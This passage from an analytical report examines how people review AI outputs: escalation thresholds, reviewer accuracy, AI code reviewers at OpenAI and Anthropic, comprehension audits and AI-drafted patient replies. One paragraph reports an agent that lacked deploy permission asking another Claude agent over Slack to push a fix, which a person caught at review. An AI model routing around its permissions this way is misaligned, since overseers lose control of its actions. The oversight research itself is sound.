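| Imaginary reviewers who are always right | 280 | 1,513 | 1,793 (93.5%) |

The third total differs from the published 91.3% only because of rounding. The AI made 236 errors, and 125 of them were in sentences that no person would have checked, so even perfect reviewers could not have fixed them. A lower threshold for escalation would have sent reviewers more of these errors, but also more correct verdicts that they might have changed to wrong ones. Sending people every sentence would have reduced accuracy to 80.6%.

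Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the results, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### The hours behind the gain

In the first experiment, raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour and each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings, which works out to about 420 hours for the whole set. At the same speed, the 280 uncertain sentences would take 61 hours. But in later experiments, which covered only the 611 sentences with a confidence of 75% or lower, raters completed about 14 ratings an hour, and at that speed the 280 sentences would take 108 hours. Unaided raters would probably take between 61 and 108 hours, because reading AI material slowed most of the later raters.

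| Arrangement for the 280 sentences | Estimated rating hours | Extra right verdicts compared with the AI | Hours per extra right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 ratings each, no help | 61 to 108 | 30 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| 5.5 ratings each, with evidence | 104 | 67 | 1.6 |
| One rating each, with evidence | 19 | 36 | 0.5 |

The last row uses the 73.3% accuracy of individual raters with evidence. The first rating of each sentence provides more than half the benefit and takes less than a fifth of the time. As in the earlier calculation for second and third readers, a manager with a long queue gains more by spreading readings over more outputs, as long as people still outperform the AI on those outputs.

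### Evidence without a verdict

The AI was worse than the raters at judging these 280 sentences, so its help could easily have misled them. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the ten groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two numbers in its row and is not a published figure.

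| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it whether it was right or wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone did not clearly do so. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a one-round version of debate, neither misled raters nor helped them, possibly because there was so much text that they ignored it. Only search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy.

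Escalation changes which kind of help works best. By the table's figures, showing the AI's verdict would work better than showing only the evidence if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the sentences, but it is right much less often on the sentences that are escalated. A hospital that tests an assistant on all its drafts could therefore choose a design that misleads doctors on the drafts escalated to them.

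The first two rows also give measured values for the break-even rule. An unaided rater corrected 61.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts (k) and overturned 28.7% of its right ones (s). If those rates held everywhere, review by one such rater would improve accuracy only where the AI had more than a 32% chance of being wrong. For a rater given evidence, the threshold falls to 24%. Specialists would presumably overturn fewer right verdicts, so it would make sense to send them outputs that are less likely to be wrong.

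The researchers also offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Raters who saw the AI's verdict relied on it as much as before.

Once the raters had more practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. In a third round with the same pool of people, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, while seeing the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Combining AI and human verdicts still worked, with overall accuracy of 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3%, because people from previous rounds could take part in that experiment. The results therefore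 support dividing the work between AI and people more strongly than they support giving raters an assistant.

### Ranking by what a review can fix

An output that is likely to be wrong may still be a poor use of a reviewer's time. Suppose answer A has an 80% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could correct the error only 10% of the time. Answer B has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer could correct the error 90% of the time. On average, reviewing A removes 0.08 errors and reviewing B removes 0.36.

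Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank outputs by

review value = (chance of being wrong × repairability × impact) / review cost.

This is close to the saving in the break-even rule divided by the cost of the review. The researchers tested it on 720 short answers built from financial reports and scientific claims. Half were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other half wrong in five ways. No people took part. A program counted an error as repaired if the evidence supplied with the answer allowed only one correction.

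At a budget of 20%, reviewers can check 144 answers. Since 360 answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking leaves 216 of them unread, a fraction of 0.600. Ranking by the chance of being wrong left 0.605 of the wrong answers unread, and ranking by review value left 0.600. Both results were at or near the best possible, so this measure could not distinguish the two rankings.

The second measure counts a wrong answer as exposed if nobody reads it or if the review cannot repair it. On this measure, exposure fell from 0.881 with the first queue to 0.716 with the second. The first queue contained about 43 repairable errors and the second about 102. There were about 160 repairable errors in total, so the best possible ranking would have filled all 144 places with them.

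The second queue led to these repairs by directing reviews away from other errors. The researchers set the repairability and impact scores by hand, and the table shows how those scores allocated the reviews.

| Type of error | Repairability | Impact | Product | Share left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise reported as a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
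| Conclusion that does not match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Claim stretched beyond its scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

Nobody would read any of the stretched claims, although each counts as twice as serious as a wrong number. A medical reply that applies a result for adults to a small child would be a stretched claim. The impact-weighted share of harm left unread rose from 0.549 under the ordinary ranking to 0.668.

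Park and colleagues give credit only for repairs, not for blocking an answer. This is too narrow for high-stakes text, because a doctor who sees that a reply is unsafe can withhold it and write another without finding a unique correction. If blocking counts as success, reviewers stop almost the same number of wrong answers with either queue, and they stop more serious ones with the ordinary queue. Review value is still a sound principle, but "repairability" should then mean the chance that a review prevents harm.

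The result also depends on the scores chosen. Raising both components of the repairability score by 0.2 eliminated the advantage, with exposure at 0.888 and 0.881. When the researchers varied the components at random by up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials. It also did better in a more realistic test where only 5% of answers were wrong. Both queues left about 16% of wrong answers unread in that test, but exposure after repair was 0.551 with review value and 0.632 without it.

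### The price of an escalation in content moderation

Better predictions of error can reduce the number of reviews needed without changing how a queue weighs those predictions. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Performance Predictors*, using models that decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. They trained a small statistical model to predict which decisions were wrong. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderation model's stated confidence, and whether that model gave one of two special answers, for insufficient evidence or for a case the rules did not cover. A manager can send cases with insufficient evidence to a senior reviewer and clarify the rules for cases they did not cover.

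GPT-4o-mini made about 900 decisions about text, of which 150 were wrong. The predictor escalated 148 of the 900 decisions to a person, while a simpler rule, based on the gap between the two most probable answers, escalated 331. The published figures imply that both caught about 100 of the errors, so the predictor needed less than half as many reviews. On the videos its advantage was smaller, and for some models it had none.

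The cost savings were much smaller than the published figures suggest. Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the predictor, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. Their formula counts each caught error twice, by leaving it out of the missed errors and also subtracting a credit for it. Without the credit, the 50 missed errors cost about $42 and the 148 reviews about $80, for a total of roughly $123. By the same calculation, the simpler rule costs about $219, much more than trusting every decision.

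The break-even rule explains why. The researchers set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so a review is worthwhile only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the decisions the predictor escalated were wrong, just above the threshold, compared with only 31% for the simpler rule. These costs are for a business that loses some customers when it makes a mistake. In medicine or law, an uncaught error can cost as much as hundreds of reviews, so it would be worth reviewing decisions that are much less likely to be wrong.

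### Errors made with full confidence

Every method that relies on a model's confidence misses errors made with high confidence. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common these errors are when models calculate figures from company filings. Three small open models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang then sampled eight more answers to check for consistency. When all eight matched the original, the answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

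Google DeepMind used the same signal, agreement between repeated attempts, to choose its 280 sentences. For one of Wang's models, Qwen3-8B, a rule that escalated every answer on which the attempts did not all agree would have sent people 17% or 18% of the answers and missed more than 60% of the errors.

Another signal comes from a probe, a simple classifier that Wang trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside the network as it writes. The table shows what share of the errors a reviewer would see by reading the 20% of answers that are most suspicious according to each signal. A random 20% of answers would contain 20% of the errors on average.

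| Model | All errors: model asked if its answer is true | All errors: probe | Confident errors: model asked if its answer is true | Confident errors: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Asking the model about its own answer was little better than chance for finding confident errors, and for Llama it was worse. The probe helped most when a model had read the right figures but combined them wrongly or got the sign wrong, but it still missed most confident errors at this budget. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also worked poorly on another. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

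A model's confidence was also of limited use for choosing which outputs to check in a simulation based on clinicians' judgements. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model worked out which course of treatment cancer patients were on. To reduce the error rate to 5%, clinicians would have had to review 81.9% of patients in random order, or 62.2% starting with the cases where the model was least confident. The paper's selection method needed 44.6%. An ideal method that picked only wrong cases needed 29.8%, so about a third of the reviews under the paper's method were avoidable.

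Because no signal catches everything, a service still needs people to check a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept.

### The reviewer who is always right

In most simulated queues, a person who opens a wrong output always fixes it. Muric and Minton state this assumption, and Bachar and colleagues build it into their costs. In the cancer study, an error is a disagreement with the clinician, so a clinician's review removes it by definition.

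The effect of the assumption can be calculated from a study at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model decide whether a picture could serve as a product's main image under 11 rules. Their system chose among a quick version of the model, a slower one that reasons first, and a human reviewer. Accuracy was 68.0% with the quick version alone and 82.8% with the full system, which sent 21.7% of the pictures to people.

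The reported accuracy counts all 305 of those pictures as correct. If reviewers were right on 80% of them, overall accuracy would be 78.5%. If reviewers only matched the 71% accuracy of Google DeepMind's unaided majority, it would be 76.6%. Escalation would still be useful, since choosing between the two versions without people gave 69.5%, but the reported gain over 69.5% would shrink by a third to almost half.

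The pictures that are hardest for the model are also likely to be hard for people. The two versions of the model failed together on subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the image, and never on objective ones, such as whether a person is visible. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can be inconsistent on subjective rules. Sending such cases to reviewers therefore means asking them the questions on which their verdicts are least reliable.

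Better simulations vary the reviewer's skill. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food-assistance payments in the United States. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and repeats the analysis at 60% and 100%. Yu and colleagues also varied reviewers' skill in their simulations of salmon forecasts, but assumed that reviewers were equally accurate on every day they saw. The Google DeepMind raters did worse on sentences that the AI had also got wrong.

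The simulations are more informative about how well a screen concentrates errors, because that requires no assumption about the reviewer.

| Study | Share sent to people | Wrong among all outputs | Wrong among those sent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, factual sentences | 15% | 12% | 40% | Real people, majority right on 71% |
| Bachar and colleagues, text moderation with GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 17% | 68% | Assumed always right |
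| Wang, financial answers from Qwen3-8B | 20% | 30% | 68% | None |
| Lyu and colleagues, product pictures | 22% | 32% | 60% | Counted as always right |

The screens raised the error rate among the outputs sent to reviewers by a factor of about two to four. The worked example assumed a factor of ten, from 3% to 30%. With a factor of four, the five experts would open 14 outputs with serious errors a day instead of 36, and at an 80% catch rate they would fix 12. A higher factor may be possible when errors are rare, since a screen can raise a 30% error rate by a factor of at most 3.3 but a 3% rate by up to 33. However, a screen for rare errors must also raise very few false alarms, and none of these four studies tested one on outputs with an error rate as low as 3%.

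## Observation of software companies where AI writes most of the code

Programmers were among the first professionals to face more AI output than they could read. On most software teams, a programmer submits finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before they join the main codebase. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Team members also learned how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes.

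Woodruff (2026) argues in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that AI agents now let developers produce code faster than they can read it. He cites as support a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The most detailed accounts of how companies responded come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company describes its own engineers, without a control group, and sells the review tools it describes.

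### A reviewer that can run the code

OpenAI has an AI system review every pull request its staff submit. Most earlier tools were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. These tools are fast but can miss a change that is correct in itself but breaks something elsewhere. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can open any file in the codebase and run code. For example, it can call a function with an empty list to test whether the function fails.

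The team tested these abilities on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people judged the comments. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole codebase and could run code. Training specifically for review improved the results further. CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic, influenced the design but was not suitable for everyday use.

### When a comment is worth a developer's time

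OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, so its reviewer misses more bugs but raises fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. Let P be the chance that a comment is right, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage if it is wrong. The expected value of the comment is

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F.

The table uses invented times. Checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, perhaps on an unnecessary edit.

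| Comment | Saving if right | Chance it is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 60 | 50% | +20 |
| The same bug, but a weaker suspicion | 60 | 15% | −4.5 |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 2 | 95% | −3.6 |
| Possible security hole | 3,000 | 5% | +135.5 |

A developer should check the security comment even though it is almost certainly wrong, while the spelling comment is almost certainly right but not worth making. The formula therefore gives no general reason to prefer precision. When an undetected error would do great harm, a reviewer that also reports weak suspicions is better by this formula.

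OpenAI's main argument for precision is that developers will bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Suppose there are 100 serious bugs. A noisy reviewer comments on 80 of them, but developers read only half of its comments, so they learn of 40 bugs. A more selective reviewer comments on 60, and developers read 90% of its comments, so they learn of 54. The result depends on how developers behave, and a bank could require its staff to answer every comment on its payment code. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between precision and the number of bugs caught through written instructions for a project.

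### What an edit shows

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the cloud. The author edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. If each flagged change received one comment, 1,000 such changes would lead to about 166 edits.

An edit does not prove that there was a bug, because the author may have accepted a harmless suggestion that an agent could implement in seconds. OpenAI notes that Codex often helped. A comment that led to no edit may still have identified a real fault that the author did not care about or understand. The lower rate for AI-written code could therefore mean that the code had fewer real faults, that the reviewer judged it less well, or that its authors knew it less well.

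These figures also don't cover bugs in the 64% of AI-written changes that received no comment. OpenAI tested recall using problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. But the test left out any bugs the earlier reviewer missed, so it measures how well one reviewer recovers another's findings. As the researchers reduced the computing available to the new reviewer, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

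The writer and the reviewer are the same model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. OpenAI monitors this by comparing how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in AI-written and human-written changes. It reports similar effectiveness on both, but the comparison would not reveal bugs that the model can neither avoid nor recognise.

Later bug fixes are better evidence because they do not depend on what the reviewer noticed. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes now need later fixes, but it gives no number, and its coding models were also improving. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

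By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside customers. At ten minutes per change, human review would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day.

### Why the training grader is a different model

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code while training the models that write it, and keeps this grader separate from the reviewer that developers see. A false alarm in training takes nobody's time, so the grader can be oversensitive and try to catch every mistake. The grader can also use extra information about the task. The deployed reviewer has to infer the developer's intent from incomplete descriptions, and each false alarm interrupts someone.

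If the same model writes and grades code, learning to score well might lead it to write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. This would be a form of reward model over-optimisation. Training separate models for writing and grading reduces that risk.

### Eight times the code at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

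Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

This is stronger evidence than a count of edits, because the bugs were real and had done harm. They had also escaped the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average. But two thirds of them would still have reached users. Anthropic does not say how many bugs there were or how many false alarms developers would have had to dismiss to catch them.

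A third is also small compared with the growth in code. If the number of harmful bugs that get past people grows in proportion to the number of lines, eight times the code produces eight times as many, and a reviewer that catches a third of them leaves 5.3 times as many as before. To keep the number level, the reviewer would have to catch seven eighths. The required share is lower if many of the extra lines are trivial or if the code has improved. According to Anthropic, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

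Other companies report mixed results. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software company's merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, while AI came to write at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, as the calculation assumes. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* cites Intercom, a software company that approves 19% of its changes automatically. Intercom's deployments doubled, while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. The two reports are compatible, because a company can have more failures but recover from each one faster. Neither report isolates the effect of automated review.

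### From approving every change to sampling approvals

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a version of the company's code reviewer for customers. Several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Anthropic was already using the system on nearly every change to its own code.

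| Measure | Result at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Changes with substantive review comments | 16% before, 54% after |
| Changes of more than 1,000 lines | 84% had findings, 7.5 on average |
| Changes of fewer than 50 lines | 31% had findings, 0.5 on average |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Less than 1% |

The rise from 16% to 54% doesn't show that people read more, because it includes the tool's own comments. The figure of less than 1% is also hard to interpret, because an engineer who disagrees with a finding may ignore it without marking it. Anthropic does describe a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service. The tool flagged it, and the engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem.

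An automated review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. If 20 minutes of an expert's time costs $50, as the earlier break-even example assumed, the expert is only two to three times as expensive. The greater saving is in labour, because a company can run hundreds of automated reviews at once without hiring anyone.

In March, the tool did not approve changes, and Anthropic called approval a human decision. By July, the team behind Claude Code increasingly relied on automated review for the product's "outer layers", though people still reviewed critical changes, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who interviewed the team that month. Claude Tag, an agent that staff use through the chat program Slack, submitted 65% of the team's product changes and saw them through to completion.

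Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, says that an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of all the company's code. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts. Some entire codebases require a person's approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge a change. The system logs the reasons for each approval, and people later check a sample weighted towards risky changes.

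This combines escalation with sampling, and both depend on how well Anthropic judges risk. If the company wrongly considers a piece of code unimportant, no one reads it before it goes through, and a later sample that favours risky changes may also miss a bug in it. Clinton does not say how large the sample is or how many faults people found in it.

Before trusting a new AI reviewer, Anthropic tests it in "shadow mode", where it posts comments that a person has to approve. Staff also try to slip malicious changes past it to test its recall, which past comments cannot measure. Clinton prefers several reviewers with narrow tasks to one general reviewer, partly because, he says, they do not share biases and blind spots. Narrow tasks and separate records of a change probably do reduce shared errors, but if all the reviewers are versions of Claude, they will still share some weaknesses.

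Human review can still catch an agent working around its permissions, as one incident at Anthropic shows. The agent could investigate failures but had no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A person stopped this at the review stage. Clinton's lesson was to restrict what agents can access, including other agents, instead of relying on the instructions given to them.

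By October, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code. In a post summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team said that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the aim of the review process as reducing manual review without increasing faults or production incidents.

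### Optional human review at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI went further in an experiment that began in August 2025. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that agents wrote every line of a product for internal use, about a million lines in five months. At first, three engineers directed the agents. Human review is optional, and agents revise each change until all the agent reviewers approve it.

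The engineers each merged an average of 3.5 changes per day. If a review took 50 minutes, as in the CriticGPT trial, each engineer would have spent nearly three hours a day reading those changes. They could perhaps have done it, but would have lost much of the speed that the experiment was meant to achieve. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the one truly scarce resource.

The team still needed some human work. For a while it spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because the agents copied bad patterns already in the codebase. It then wrote its standards as rules that programs could enforce, and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Like a rubric, the rules save expert time. Lopopolo thinks the method is right for a setting where mistakes take little effort to fix and waiting wastes a lot of time. He does not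 yet know whether such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents across the whole research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

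Bodkin and colleagues object that a person who intervenes was paying attention but may have reacted to an error message without reading the code. They also point out that neither company publishes a measure of what its staff understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Human review in open-source AI projects

Open-source projects publish their review records, so outsiders can measure how people review code. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Together, the repositories merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter.

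The researchers looked for traces that AI tools leave, such as a signature in the description of a change. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted changes had such a trace. The true share of changes made with AI is higher, since many tools leave no trace. The researchers counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, probably with automation.

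The table leaves out those 42 accounts. Its last two rows are calculated from the published monthly totals.

| Measure | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

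People reviewed ordinary changes about as often as before but commented less than half as much per line. They reviewed AI-written changes less often, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. The gap may reflect which projects use AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

The share of changes that a person reviewed was stable for ordinary changes but fell from 76% to 68% when the 42 high-volume accounts are included. These accounts produced about 5% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15% in mid-2026, and people reviewed only 20% of their changes in June 2026. Part of the decline comes from new projects joining the sample. Among projects active throughout, people reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026.

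### Whether fewer comments mean less understanding

Larger code changes explain much of the fall in review comments, though Bodkin and colleagues say the fall suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. Among changes with no trace of AI, the average reviewed change grew by 65%, while comments per change fell by 24%. The growth in size alone would have lowered comments per line by 39%, which on a proportional scale is about two thirds of the total fall in that rate.

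Larger changes need more reading, so this does not remove the concern. But the extra lines may include tests or generated files, which the study counts but few people would comment on. The study does not count comments by AI reviewers, and if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious mistakes, a person has less to say after an equally careful reading. The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. By October 2025, when AI traces appeared in only about 3% of changes, comments per line had already fallen by 28% on changes without such traces.

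Comments are also a poor measure of how well reviewers understood a change. A reviewer who studies a sound change for an hour leaves no comments, and neither does one who approves it after a glance. Even outside the high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had any human comment on particular lines. To find out what reviewers understood, a researcher would have to record their reading time, plant faults for them to find, or question them.

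Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they were not significantly faster. The participants were learners working on their own code, so the result may not apply to an experienced engineer reviewing a familiar system. But it shows that someone can finish a programming task with AI without gaining the understanding that used to come from doing the task.

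### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure understanding by asking for it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, and question the people responsible for it. The process has five main steps:

1. Auditors study the code, results and records without telling the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn the work afresh.
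3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains the work without AI help, and the auditors ask follow-up questions.
4. The auditors pass the work, pass it on conditions, or fail it. The team can appeal.
5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has repaired the gap.

The team must show that it thoroughly understands the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that led to it, and that it knows the findings and analysis well. No single member has to know everything, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect. The Claude Code team could therefore pass even though nobody has a complete picture of its codebase.

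The paper illustrates the grading with two fictional cases. In the first, a team's program trains several versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one for others to use. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes runs that stop early. But the code fills in those runs' missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could be promoted. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change.

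In the second case, an engineer cannot explain a strange test result and gives a poor argument for ignoring it. The team still passes the audit because the engineer knows what happened, what remains unexplained and why the release went ahead. The auditors only recommend better practice. An audit therefore measures whether people understand their work, not whether the work is correct.

### The cost of an audit and the objections to it

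Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. The proposed pilot would run 22, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. It would take two auditors about three months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. That is about 52 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. Audits take too much time to replace the reading of individual changes, but they can reveal that a laboratory is losing its understanding.

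Nobody fully understands why a large neural network behaves as it does, so Bodkin and colleagues do not require contributors to explain a model's internals beyond what the field knows. Contributors might try to study at the last minute, but the short notice and follow-up questions should make that difficult. They might also become scapegoats for a system they could not control, so the proposal bans penalties for individuals.

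Independence is harder to secure. An auditor whose income or access depends on the laboratory has a reason to be lenient, especially when a failed audit would delay a release. Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside oversight and, ideally, rules that stop a laboratory from choosing its own auditor. Competition would still push laboratories to weaken the standard unless all of them had to meet it.

Auditors may also grade less consistently than the plan requires. The pilot would succeed if auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. The physicians in HealthBench agreed on only 77.5% of their yes-or-no verdicts, and the depth of someone's understanding is probably harder to judge than whether a reply meets a written criterion.

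The deepest disagreement is over whether people need to understand the code. If AI reviewers catch more bugs than people do, a company might be safer relying on them. Bodkin and colleagues answer that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has proved that AI review is adequate. Their argument is reasonable for work on more powerful AI systems, where a flaw shared by the models that write and review the code could spread to their successors. It is weaker for ordinary bugs, because nobody has proved human review adequate either, and the bugs behind Anthropic's incidents had passed human review.

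### Is scalable oversight already in production?

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI had described its reviewer ten months earlier, so the statement is true only if read narrowly.

These companies' accounts of code review do not describe debate or amplification. No opposing model argues against OpenAI's reviewer, and no theorem connects a developer's judgement of one comment to the correctness of the whole change. But scalable oversight also includes AI critiques that help a person judge a model's work, as in OpenAI's earlier trials with summaries and code. OpenAI's reviewer provides such critiques daily on code that people no longer have time to read closely. Anthropic's system does the same where a person gives the final approval. Where Claude both reviews and merges a change, the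 process is automated and people check a sample.

The laboratories have therefore deployed a form of scalable oversight without publishing measurements of how well it works. The earlier experiments compared people with and without AI help on material with known faults, but none of the company accounts does so. A company could plant faults in some changes, assign changes at random to human review, AI review or both, and record the faults caught and the hours spent. Anthropic already does part of this by planting malicious changes to test new AI reviewers, but Clinton gives no results from these tests.

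## Records from medicine and law: professionals who sign AI-drafted text

A qualified person must approve each AI-drafted reply to a patient and sign each AI-drafted brief to a court, so every output gets some expert review. A software company, by contrast, can decide that nobody needs to read changes to the less important parts of its code. Court records and trials with doctors give some idea of how many errors doctors and lawyers catch in their reviews.

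### Drafted replies to patients

Nearly 90% of American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and the volume of messages has grown greatly since the COVID-19 pandemic began. Several large systems now have a language model draft the replies. The doctor can edit and send the draft, or ignore it and write a new reply.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 studies. In three live pilots with GPT-4, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports higher use at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages.

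The drafts saved little or no time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford and found no change in the time they spent reading or writing, although they reported less workload and exhaustion. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 122 physicians, some with drafts and some without. Those with drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply and sent longer replies. At the hospital with 58% use, slower reading offset the time saved by faster writing. Researchers at New York University did find a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, but warned that reviewing and editing might offset it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response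 times*.

The low rate of use may explain much of this. If 20 seconds is 7% of the time a reply takes, a reply takes nearly five minutes. Suppose it takes five, and that finishing a usable draft takes one, so each draft used saves four minutes before counting the time spent reading drafts. If doctors use 20% of the drafts, the average saving is 0.2 × 4 minutes, or 48 seconds per message, so the drafts save time overall only if doctors can read and judge each one in less than that. At 58% use, the limit is 2.3 minutes.

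*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. A doctor who read every draft would read five for each reply sent. Under the assumptions above, the doctor would have less than ten seconds per draft.

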